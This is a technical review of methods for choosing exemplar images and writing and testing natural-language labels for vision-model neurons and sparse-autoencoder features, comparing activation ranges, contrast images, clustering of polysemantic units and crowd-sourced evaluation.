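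Meissen and colleagues checked the score on 14 facial attributes, such as eyeglasses and beards, for which SynthFace provides ground truth. They trained a linear classifier for each attribute and treated its direction as the unit. The true names scored 88.2%, and the labels from their pipeline scored 85.2% with random contrast images. The true names scored below 100% partly because the classifiers make mistakes. Most labels were close to the true names, but "red lipstick" became "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

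GPT-4.1 was the only judge. If it can't recognise something in a tissue patch, a correct label for it will score badly. The paper has no comparison with a pathologist's answers. GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to favour its own labels, though, since Qwen3-VL's labels for faces often scored higher.

The scores also vary with the choice of test images. When Meissen and colleagues repeated an evaluation five times with different test images, the standard deviation was 0.33 points. From this they calculate that a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 0.6 points for faces, 0.9 for tissue and 0.5 for satellite pictures.

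Those thresholds assume five runs of each method. The paper doesn't make clear whether each figure in the tables comes from a single run. If it does, the thresholds should be multiplied by $\sqrt{5}$, giving about 1.3, 2.0 and 1.1 points. The thresholds also don't include the variation from drawing a different exemplar set.

### The number of images and their layout

More images gave better labels on all three collections:

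| Number of images | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faces, GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL | 48.2 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Tissue, GPT-4.1 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
| Satellite, GPT-4.1 | 63.4 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.7 |

The describer received both active and inactive images. A full grid holds 24 pictures, so the last column probably means 24 of each kind.

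With GPT-4.1, at least 84% of the total gain came from the first 8 images. Going from 16 to 24 images added 1.2 points for faces, 0.2 for tissue and 0.7 for satellite pictures. Dravid and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's judgements of whether a neuron had a single meaning became stable only at around 20 images, so a set large enough to produce a decent label may still be too small to show that the neuron has a single meaning.

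The face collection gained the most, perhaps because two faces differ in many small ways. A describer given one face that activates the feature and one that doesn't can't tell whether the feature concerns the hair, the expression, the clothing or the lighting.

The best layout also depended on the collection. For faces, GPT-4.1 did best with one grid of active images and another of inactive ones (59.9%, against 56.1% for separate images). For tissue and satellite images, it did better with separate images than with the two grids, by 1.7 points in both collections. Meissen and colleagues think grids suit faces because the faces line up, so a describer can compare the same spot across images.

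### The activation range

To vary the activation range, they ranked the images that activate a feature, set a lower percentile and drew images at random from everything above it. A lower percentile of 80 means random draws from the top fifth of the active images. They compared this with taking the most extreme images:

| Lower percentile | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 | Most extreme images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
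| Faces, GPT-4.1 | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | **65.0** | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL | 58.6 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 | **66.4** | 64.6 |
| Tissue, GPT-4.1 | 68.8 | **69.9** | 69.5 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 63.6 |
| Satellite, GPT-4.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 | **71.2** | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 |

The most extreme images scored 6.3 points lower than the best percentile on tissue and 6.2 points lower on satellite pictures, differences far larger than the noise. On faces with GPT-4.1, the gap was only 0.9 points. The similarity filter of Hoang and colleagues scored 64.2% on faces, 63.5% on tissue and 64.5% on satellite pictures, about the same as the most extreme images.

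The exact best percentile is much less certain. On tissue, every lower percentile from 10 to 90 scored between 68.2% and 69.9%. On satellite pictures, percentiles 10 and 50 differed by 0.4 points, which is below even the lower significance threshold.

The best scores may also have been partly luck. When Meissen and colleagues reused the best settings for their contrast experiments, random contrast images scored 68.4% on tissue and 69.6% on satellite pictures, both about 1.5 points below the best in the table. So it's reasonable to avoid the extremes on collections like these, but not to copy 40 or 50 exactly.

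They give two reasons why the extremes do badly on real images. One is that the images at the very top are often outliers. Their example is a feature for hypochromasia (weakly stained tissue) that may activate most strongly on empty slides, which have hardly any stain but aren't typical of the concept. A describer that saw only those slides would probably answer "blank background".

The other reason is that the top images are too alike for the describer to work out what the active images generally have in common. The stripe unit's 20 zebra images have this problem, although none is an outlier.

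Another experiment is needed to separate the two explanations. Leaving out the top 1% of active images should fix most of the problem if outliers are the cause, but not if the cause is a lack of variety. The selection formula includes an upper percentile for excluding such images, but the published comparison varies only the lower percentile.

In the table, 4.7 of the 6.3 points lost on tissue disappeared between the 90th percentile and the most extreme images, as one would expect if a few odd pictures at the very top were responsible. On satellite pictures, more than half of the loss had already occurred by the 90th percentile, so variety may matter more there.

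On faces, raising the lower percentile from 10 to 80 improved GPT-4.1's labels by 5.7 points, even though the test images come from the whole active range, which ought to favour exemplars drawn from the whole range too. Meissen and colleagues think that outliers are not a problem on faces because SynthFace is a controlled synthetic collection. That explains why high percentiles do little harm there, but not why they improve the labels.

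A likely explanation is that many faces that only weakly activate a feature don't clearly show what it detects. Goldberg and colleagues similarly found that, for concept vectors, the strongest responses were the most reliable.

Even the range that worked best for faces, the top fifth, is much wider than top-k selection. The average face feature is active on about 4% of the 75,801 training images, or roughly 3,000. The top fifth of those is about 600 images, and the describer receives a few dozen of them at most.

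All these percentiles refer to the images on which an SAE feature is active. For an ordinary neuron, a researcher would first have to choose a cut-off for "active", and Meissen and colleagues didn't test how that choice affects labels.

### Random, nearest and generated contrast images

With the range fixed at its best setting for each collection, they compared four kinds of contrast image with none:

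| Contrast images | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random, weakly activating | 65.9 | **66.9** | **68.4** | **69.6** |
| Nearest by feature activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | **67.2** | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random contrast images scored higher than no contrast images in every column. The gain was 14 points for Qwen3-VL, 3.9 for GPT-4.1 on faces and 2.3 on satellite pictures. On tissue it was 0.6 points, which is within the noise, and average precision and recall were slightly lower than without contrast images. As in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, adding contrast images also gives the describer more pictures, so the gain may not come entirely from the contrast.

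The generated pairs are an attempt to make two pictures that differ only in the target feature. Each pair starts from the embedding $z$ of an image. Meissen and colleagues move it along the feature's direction $v$ until the activation $a(z)$ reaches a target $a^*$:

$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,\bigl(a^* - a(z)\bigr).$$

They do this once with a high target and once with a low one. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) then turns both embeddings into pictures.

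With GPT-4.1 as the describer, generated pairs gave the best labels for faces, 1.3 points ahead of random contrast images. With Qwen3-VL, they scored 2.2 points below random images, so their advantage depends on the describer even for faces. On tissue, labels from generated pairs scored 7.3 points lower than labels written without contrast images.

Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of concept. A generator can remove glasses or a hat without changing the rest of the face. But many features of tissue and satellite pictures, such as "open water", describe the whole image, and it isn't clear what the same picture would look like without open water.

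That is plausible, but the method also replaces the real active images with synthetic ones. If the generator draws tissue badly, the describer loses its good examples and also gets poor contrasts. Pairing real active images with generated inactive ones would show which problem matters more. Running the generated images back through the vision model, as Gu and colleagues did with their edits, would show whether the feature changed.

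The two methods often succeed on different face features. Meissen and colleagues counted a score above 75% as a success:

| Result on face features | Number of features |
|---|---:|
| Both methods succeed | 116 |
| Only random contrast images succeed | 60 |
| Only generated pairs succeed | 54 |
| Neither succeeds | 281 |

Keeping the better of the two labels for each feature raises the average to 72.1%. Part of that increase is luck, because the higher of two noisy scores overestimates the label's true score on average. A researcher who combines methods this way should choose each label on one set of held-out images and report its score on another.

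They also tried generated pairs on features from four other vision models, and the average scores for faces were between 64.0% and 69.2%. But they didn't repeat the comparison with random images on those models.

### Why close matches did worse than random images

The nearest-neighbour results are the most surprising ones in the table. Matched contrast images ought to rule out properties that random ones leave open, such as a horse's shape for the stripe unit. Yet both kinds of nearest neighbour did worse than random images in every column, and with GPT-4.1 they did worse than no contrast images. (Qwen3-VL still did better with them than with none.)

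Meissen and colleagues conclude that pairs of real images that differ only in the target concept are rare. Their search method may have made such pairs harder to find. They took an image that activated the feature, shifted its embedding until the feature reached a chosen inactive level, then retrieved the real image closest to the shifted embedding. One version measured closeness by the angle between embeddings, and the other by the activations of all the features.

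The chosen level was high in the inactive range; for faces, it was the 90th percentile of the inactive images' values. The search formulas also don't require the retrieved image to be inactive. Since the shift changes only one feature's direction, the closest real image could easily be another active one, or the starting image unless the code excludes it.

For the stripe unit, a shifted zebra might still be closer to another zebra than to any horse. The prompt says that the second group lacks the pattern, so a zebra in that group would rule out both "zebras" and "stripes". The describer would then have to name some accidental difference between the two groups.

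FALCON, the method of Kalibhat and colleagues, differs in requiring matches to have a below-average activation and in never showing them to a describer.

The generated pairs suggest that the search is the more likely cause. They are also close matches, and a describer sees them directly, yet GPT-4.1 produced its best labels for faces with them. This isn't conclusive, because using the generated pairs also changed the active images.

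The nearest-neighbour result does not contradict any strong evidence for matched images, because neither Kalibhat and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues measured how much matched contrast images add.

The score may also miss some of the benefit of matched images. Suppose a feature tracks one concept with an F1 of $\phi$, but its label names a different concept that appears with the right one a fraction $c$ of the time. Meissen and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the wrong label scores about $c\phi$. With $\phi = 0.95$ and $c = 0.9$, the wrong label still scores about 0.86.

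Matched contrast images should help most with mistakes like this one, but such mistakes barely lower a label's test score. If the 100 inactive test images for the stripe unit were drawn at random from dataset A, only about 2 would show horses, so a label that wrongly included horses would score almost as well as one that didn't.

This could explain why matched images bring no gain, but not why they lower GPT-4.1's scores by 2 to 6 points compared with none. To find out, a researcher could repeat the nearest-neighbour search among inactive images only, keep the prompt the same, and score the labels on matched test pairs as well as random ones.

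## Secondary behaviours that a selection exposes or hides

An exemplar set drawn from a wide activation range often contains images that don't look alike. The unit may be polysemantic, or it may respond to one broad concept that appears in many kinds of image, as the invented stripe unit does. Or its weak activations may have no stable meaning, so the weaker images are little better than a random sample.

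Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, predicted which of two images would activate a unit more by choosing the one that looked more like the unit's nine strongest images. The predictions became less accurate as the test images became less extreme. Accuracy would fall whether the weaker images showed a second concept, another form of the same concept, or nothing in particular.

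New images, chosen to test each explanation, can separate the cases:

| Explanation | Example | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic unit | Dog faces and cupcakes | New dog faces and new cupcakes both activate the unit, but other things with the same shape and colour don't |
| One broad concept | Zebras, striped fabrics and fences | Striped things from outside these groups, such as tigers, activate the unit, and plain fabrics don't |
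| Weak activations with no stable meaning | Pool tables at the top, nothing recognisable below | New images that fit the label of the weak group activate the unit no more than random images do |

New evidence can move a unit from one row to another. For example, a unit might respond to both dog faces and cupcakes, which can be round and brown with dark spots. If a brown button also activates the unit strongly, "round brown things with dark spots" is a better label than "dog faces or cupcakes".

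### What units respond to at lower activations

Real units provide examples of all three cases. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco looked for them in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, which extends Network Dissection from the highest activations to the whole range. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the unit's non-zero activations at every position in every image.
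2. Divide them into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together. Since activations are single numbers, each group is an interval.
3. For each interval, find the formula of three annotated concepts that best matches the positions where the activation falls inside it, as measured by IoU. A formula joins concepts with OR, AND or AND NOT.

The activations were grouped with k-means because fixed percentiles can split a single concept's activations between two ranges. Using ten or fifteen groups mostly produced the same labels as using five. A new way of estimating IoU made it possible to skip most candidate formulas, which cut the search from over an hour per unit to under two minutes.

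The table shows their main results for the last layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier, with ADE20k as the probing dataset. Coverage is the average share of a range's active area that falls inside the concepts in its label.

| Activation range | Ranges with a default label | Coverage | Predictions changed by masking the range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 54% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 49% | 12.9% |
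| 3 | 1% | 33% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 22% | 13.8% |

A default label is a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues noticed that a few of these kept recurring for different units, so they ran the method on untrained networks, where every range got a label of this kind. The search always returns its best formula, and colours cover so much of any photograph that they overlap with almost any pattern of activity, which is also why coverage is highest for the least meaningful labels.

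It would be easy to conclude that the lowest range is noise. But masking it still changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, so the network uses these activations even though the concept list can't describe them. (The ranges probably contain very different numbers of activations, so the last column doesn't show which range matters most per activation.)

The range without a clear meaning can also be in the middle rather than at the bottom. In a DenseNet161 layer whose activations can be negative, 95% of the middle ranges had default labels, compared with 5% of the lowest and 5% of the highest. Whether a range has a clear meaning here depends on its distance from zero, so researchers should look at images with strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones.

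In the activation ranges above those given default labels, some units responded to related concepts throughout. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose. Neuron 368 responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, namely windmill, closet and amusement park. A label based only on its strongest images would omit the concepts found in its lower ranges.

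La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic. Earlier work by Mu and Andreas, which covered only the highest activations, had put the figure at 31%. Both figures depend on someone's view of which concepts are related, and La Rosa and colleagues describe their count as subjective and only an indication.

Part of the increase must come simply from checking more labels. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), counts a unit as polysemantic if at least one of its ranges has a polysemantic label. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of that, the share of units would be

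$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%.$$

A real unit's ranges aren't independent, so this comparison is rough. Still, the 85% is no evidence that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

All these labels also come from a fixed list of annotated concepts, which is another limitation for image captioning. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that captioning methods could start from the same activation ranges, but leave this to future research. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) drops the fixed list and still labels activation ranges separately.

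Splitting images by activation can only separate two concepts if they activate the unit to different degrees. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes one polysemantic neuron in a language model whose activation ranges for different concepts were partly separate, and another whose ranges overlapped completely. If dog faces and cupcakes both activate a unit at 8 to 10, every activation band that contains one will contain the other, so the researcher has to separate the images by what they show.

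### Keeping only the images that look alike

The similarity filter of Hoang and colleagues starts with the 50 images that activate a unit most strongly. It compares their CLIP embeddings $h$ and keeps the 36 images with the smallest diameter:

$$S^* = \underset{|S| = 36}{\arg\min}\; \max_{u,v \in S} \lVert h(u) - h(v) \rVert_2 .$$

The diameter is the distance between the two least similar images in the set, so one odd image is enough to make it large.

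They use the filter mainly because GPT-4V tends to refuse mixed sets of images. It can also give vague answers like "a variety of objects in different settings". They also cite Kalibhat and colleagues' observation that sets of similar images are more likely to correspond to one interpretable concept.

Using the filter, Hoang and colleagues obtained interpretable concepts for 99 of the first 100 output units of an ImageNet classifier. But the network was trained to use each of those units for a single class, so discarding images should lose little in this test.

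The filter can remove a rare secondary behaviour completely, but it leaves a mixed set when the top 50 images are evenly split between two behaviours. Suppose images of the same thing are always more alike than images of different things. If the top 50 contain 40 dog faces and 10 cupcakes, the filter keeps 36 dog faces and no cupcakes. If they contain 25 of each, the 36 images it keeps must include at least 11 of each.

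A larger pool makes the filter stricter. For a CLIP model, Hoang and colleagues selected from the 100 images that activated the unit most strongly. If they again kept 36, a concept found in 60 of the 100 could still be left out entirely, provided the other 40 images looked more alike. From 60 varied photographs of people and 40 near-identical logos, the filter would select only logos, because its formula doesn't account for how common a concept is or how strongly it activates the unit.

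I think the filter is reasonable for a researcher who wants to find one thing that a unit definitely responds to. The researcher should report how many images the filter discarded along with the label. Running the describer on those images too takes little extra work, and if they all show the same thing, such as cupcakes, the researcher has found the second behaviour.

### Labelling each group separately

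A researcher can cluster the exemplars and label each cluster, rather than discard the images that don't fit. Clustering requires a measure of similarity between images, and methods differ mainly in which measure they use.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, group images by how the network arrived at the activation. Their assumption is that a unit which responds to two features receives them from different units in the layer below. For each of the 100 strongest images, they estimate how much each lower unit $i$ contributed to the activation of unit $k$:

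$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the two activations. They then divide the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters with k-means. In an ImageNet classifier, this separated hairy dogs from mazes for one unit, and lipstick from boars for another.

Clustering the images by contributions gave better-separated groups than clustering them by all of the layer's activations, as measured by CLIP distances between the cropped regions that activated the unit. The layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. One unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contained different things, such as airplanes and boats, which made the images seem less alike than they were for that unit. Clustering DINOv2 embeddings of the crops worked slightly better than clustering by contributions. This is convenient for labelling, since a researcher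 who has the crops can cluster them without analysing the network's connections.

Whole pictures are riskier because the label can describe the scene instead of the part that activated the neuron. In an example from *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), five pictures of indoor scenes led to a label about rooms. The label changed to lamps when the images also showed where the neuron was active. An algorithm that clusters whole pictures might likewise sort them by type of room.

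By default, PURE splits every unit in two, whether or not it has two behaviours. Dreyer and colleagues show a unit that responds to white spots and splits into one group for spots on dark round objects and another for spots on birds' wings. A describer that labelled each group separately could easily miss that both groups contain white spots. So different inputs from the layer below are evidence of two behaviours but don't prove that the behaviours are unrelated.

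*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) also groups a unit's strong activations by contributions from the layer below, but does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and can leave ambiguous cases out. It then splits the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster, whose activations add up exactly to the original unit's activation. One DINOv2 unit became two subunits and another became four.

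Each subunit has its own activation on every image, so a researcher can rank the dataset by that activation and choose exemplars as for any other unit. Bağcı and colleagues tested how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole probing dataset, including weak activations. The average score was 10.5 for the original units and 34.1 for the subunits. But they find the subunits by clustering the strongest activations, so a behaviour that appears only at moderate levels gets no subunit unless they also include weaker activations.

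In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) automatically name clusters of image patches that activate the same unit. They crop the 50 patches that activate the unit most, divide their CLIP embeddings into two to five clusters, and match each cluster with text from a list of 1,602 prompts. Their polysemanticity index combines how separate the clusters are, how well they match the class labels, and how clearly each one matches a single prompt.

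I wouldn't rely on the index to decide whether a unit has several behaviours. Its estimate of how separate clusters would be by chance comes from rotating all the embeddings together, which leaves every distance unchanged, so any clusters remain. The index also changes a good deal with the number of patches. The ranking of units based on 40 patches had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking based on 50.

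Their test of the clusters is more useful. For 10 units, they replaced the most activating patch with another and measured the change in activation. Patches from the same cluster raised the activation, while patches from the unit's other cluster lowered it. This suggests that the clusters differ in a way that matters to the network. The drop is odd, though, because the unit supposedly responds to both clusters, and patches from both were among the 50 that activated it most. Perhaps a patch activates the unit less when it doesn't fit the surrounding picture.

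None of these studies uses a captioning model to describe each cluster. Dreyer and colleagues don't label their clusters, Bağcı and colleagues write example labels by hand, and Gupta and Kumar choose from a list. The closest examples of a full procedure come from research on language models. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples sentences at several high percentiles of a unit's activations, clusters them, and has a language model summarise the most strongly activating sentences in each cluster. *NeuronScope* (2026) also describes separate groups of triggers, on the grounds that a single description hides mixed meanings and makes activations harder to predict.

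### How many images a second behaviour needs

Clustering can't recover a behaviour that is missing from the sample. If the behaviour makes up a share $p$ of the sampled range, the chance that $n$ random images contain no example of it is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n.$$

If a behaviour makes up 5% of the range, a selection of 20 images will miss it completely 36% of the time. It will include one or two examples 57% of the time, and a describer or a clustering algorithm could easily treat those as outliers. It will include three or more only about 8% of the time.

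Setting the chance of a miss to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is roughly $3/p$. To have three or more examples with the same confidence, a researcher needs roughly $6.3/p$ images. The exact numbers are:

| Share of the sampled range | Images for a 95% chance of at least one | Images for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---:|---:|---:|
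| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

Recognising a group takes at least three examples. These numbers refer to the images to sample and cluster, not the images to show the describer. Embedding 124 images takes very little computing, and the describer can then receive a few from each cluster.

The share $p$ depends on the range of images sampled. Suppose a unit has 1,000 active images, and the 50 that show a second behaviour all rank between 601 and 800. They make up 5% of the active images, 25% of that band, and none of the top 100. Taking 20 random images from each of five equal bands would yield five examples of the second behaviour on average, the same as taking 100 random images from the whole range. But with bands, they would all be in one set of 20, where a describer labelling that band would probably notice them.

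No sample size helps if the range excludes the behaviour, or if the probing dataset has no examples of it.

### A procedure for finding several behaviours

Put together, these methods suggest the following procedure. No published study seems to have tested all of it on captions for vision units.

1. **Widen the range.** Divide the active images into about five bands and draw at least 25 from each, which gives 125 in total. That is enough for a behaviour that makes up 5% of the active images. If activations can be negative, sample the negative end separately.
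2. **Cluster the images.** Crop each one to the region that activated the unit, embed the crops, and use an algorithm that can return a single cluster or leave images out.
3. **Label each cluster.** Show the describer up to 20 images from one cluster at a time, with their activations. Record how many images the cluster has and where they fall in the activation range. Also label a few random sets from the probing dataset, and distrust any cluster label that resembles the ones for the random sets.
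4. **Look for a shared concept.** Show the describer a few images from every cluster and ask what they have in common. Keep the separate labels as well, because a describer can usually find something that any set of pictures shares.
5. **Confirm on new images.** For each label, find images that fit it and similar ones that don't, and compare their activations.

For the stripe unit, step 2 would probably return zebras, striped fabrics, and fences and blinds, which could pass for three unrelated behaviours. Step 4 would suggest parallel stripes. In step 5, the researcher would test tigers and barcodes, which have stripes but belong to none of the clusters, along with plain fabrics and horses. If the tigers and barcodes activate the unit but the plain fabrics and horses don't, one label is enough. If only new zebras, striped fabrics and fences activate it, the unit needs three labels. If new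 fences activate it no more than random pictures do, the researcher should drop the fence label and record the activation below which the other labels stop applying.

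## Testing a label on images outside the exemplar set

To test a label on new images, a researcher has to decide again which dataset to use, how strongly the images should activate the unit, and which inactive images to include. If those choices are the same as the ones behind the exemplar set, the test will miss whatever that set missed.

Changing the activation cut-off alone can reverse a result. Suppose the researcher tests two labels for the invented stripe unit, "zebras" and "striped patterns", on dataset A. Precision ($P$) is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall ($R$) is the share of activating images that fit the label. (Some papers swap the two names because they use the activation to predict the concept, rather than the concept to predict the activation.) F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$.

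| Label | Counts as active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "zebras" | 1 or above | 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| "striped patterns" | 1 or above | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "zebras" | above 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "striped patterns" | above 7 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.11 |

With the cut-off at 1, the score measures how well a label covers everything that activates the unit. With the cut-off at 7, it measures how well the label picks out what activates the unit strongly. Both measures are reasonable, but a researcher who takes exemplars from the top of the ranking and tests the label only there will conclude that "zebras" is a perfect label. The F1 score of Meissen and colleagues avoids this by covering the whole active range.

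Correlation needs no cut-off because it compares each image's activation with a 1 if the image fits the label or a 0 if it doesn't. If every image in dataset A has the middle activation for its group, the correlation is 0.57 for "zebras", 0.83 for "striped patterns" and 0.88 for "zebras and striped fabric". The last label scores highest because the fences activate the unit so weakly that leaving them out improves the match. Correlation therefore gives more weight to strong activations, though it doesn't ignore the others.

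### Ratings of the strongest images

In the most common test, people see the images that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall.

The stripe unit's top 20 images are all zebras, so raters would accept "zebras", but they would also have to accept "animals". They never see the horses, which barely activate the unit and would show that "animals" is too broad, or the fences, which would show that "zebras" is too narrow. The test measures recall, but only at the top of the ranking and often on the same images that the describer saw.

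### Sampling test images by importance

A better test would have people check the label against every image in the dataset, but *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this costs about $600 for one label on a 50,000-image dataset. A small random sample is cheaper but contains few images that fit a rare label. If a researcher tested the label "zebras" on 180 random images from dataset A, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none contained a zebra.

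Their solution is importance sampling, which draws the most informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is an average over the dataset,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \bar a_i\,\bar c_i,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is 1 or 0 for whether the image fits the label, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images with a large product contribute most to the average, so errors about them matter most. The method has four steps:

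1. Have SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimate how likely each image is to fit the label.
2. Draw images with probability proportional to the size of $\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$, using SigLIP's estimates for $\bar c_i$. Make 20% of the draws at random from the whole dataset, so that every image has some chance.
3. Ask people whether each drawn image fits the label.
4. Multiply each image's contribution by $p/q$, its probability under random sampling divided by its actual probability.

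If SigLIP recognises every zebra, about three-quarters of the images drawn for the label "zebras" would show zebras. Each zebra image is then about 126 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample, so step 4 gives it 1/126 of the weight. Without that correction, the sample would make zebras look far more common than they are.

Importance sampling works best when SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per unit, it cut the average error from 68% with random sampling to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP detected at about chance level, the error barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.8%. A researcher working with medical scans, which SigLIP may recognise poorly, might therefore benefit little.

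### Correcting for careless raters

The people rating the images also make mistakes. In a trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters answered wrongly about 23% of the time. If a concept occurs in one image per thousand, a rater with that error rate who looks at random images would wrongly accept about 300 images for every one they correctly accept.

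Taking the majority of three raters still leaves an error rate of 13%, if their mistakes are independent. Oikarinen and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the image fits the label, given the votes. If $y$ of $m$ raters say yes, each rater errs at rate $\eta$, and the probability before any votes is $\beta$, this is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}+(1-\beta)\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}.$$

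With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.23$, three yes votes out of three give a 66% probability that an image fits the label, while two out of three give only 15%. A majority vote would treat both images as certain to fit. Another version replaces the fixed $\beta$ of 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each image.

Importance sampling cut the number of images needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the new way of combining votes cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they lowered the estimated cost of testing 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported that sampling gave a roughly 30-fold saving and that the total cost fell from $108,000 to $720, but it measured an error rate of only 13%, on five neurons with clear concepts. The later figures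 come from ten neurons and are safer to rely on.

Even with these improvements, the estimate for a single label is rough. With 180 images and three raters each, the expected error is 20% to 25% of the true correlation. The estimate is accurate enough to compare methods across 100 neurons, but not to choose between two similar labels for one neuron.

### How five labelling methods ranked

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested five methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Two were CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. The others were:

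- Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In this study it could use only one concept.
- INVERT, which picks the class name that best separates images with high activations from those with low ones.
- MAIA, an agent built on a language model, which looks at the strongest images and can also generate or edit images before it writes a label.

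The table shows each method's average correlation, with and without SigLIP's help in combining the votes.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ResNet-50, people and SigLIP | Transformer, people only | Transformer, people and SigLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
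| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect focus on the images that activate a neuron most strongly and produce labels that are too specific.

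That conclusion fits the rest of the evidence on top-k selection, but the ranking of methods supports it less strongly than it appears to. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to find its labels, so using SigLIP to help with the votes probably favours that method. With people's votes alone, Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant on either network ($p = 0.06$ and $p = 0.43$). INVERT also uses the whole ranking of images, and it did no better than CLIP-Dissect, which uses the top 100. The methods also differ in vocabulary and in many other ways besides the images they use.

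Compositional Explanations describes only a neuron's highest activations, while the clustered version by La Rosa and colleagues uses the same concept list to describe all five activation ranges. In automated tests with SigLIP in place of people, Oikarinen and colleagues found that covering all five ranges raised the correlation from 0.140 to 0.151 on the ResNet-50 and from 0.047 to 0.057 on the transformer. These gains are small for a label with five times as many concepts. This may be because the annotated concept list lacks most of the animal species that these classifiers learn to recognise.

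The choice of test images affects how Describe-and-Dissect compares with CLIP-Dissect. When Bai and colleagues asked people to judge labels against each unit's 10 strongest images, they chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best about 63% of the time, more often than those of CLIP-Dissect and two other methods. When labels were tested over the whole range of activations, CLIP-Dissect tied with Describe-and-Dissect in people's votes on the ResNet-50 and beat it in the other three columns. The two studies used different neurons, and the later one replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a small Llama model, so the test images may not explain the whole change.

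The correlations are mostly low. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things (one responds to both trains and invertebrates), so no single concept can match them well. A few transformer neurons have much higher correlations, including one for mountain goats with a correlation above 0.5.

### Generating test images from the label

A test that draws its images from the probing dataset can't check a label against things the dataset lacks. CoSy, which Kopf and colleagues used to test FALCON, avoids this by generating its test images from the label. It averages each activation map into one number, then compares the numbers for the generated images with those for a control set of ordinary photographs.

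They use two scores for the comparison. One is AUROC, with the generated pictures as the images that contain the concept. The other is the mean activation difference,

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean}(A_1) - \text{mean}(A_0)}{\text{sd}(A_0)},$$

where $A_1$ holds the activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ those on the controls.

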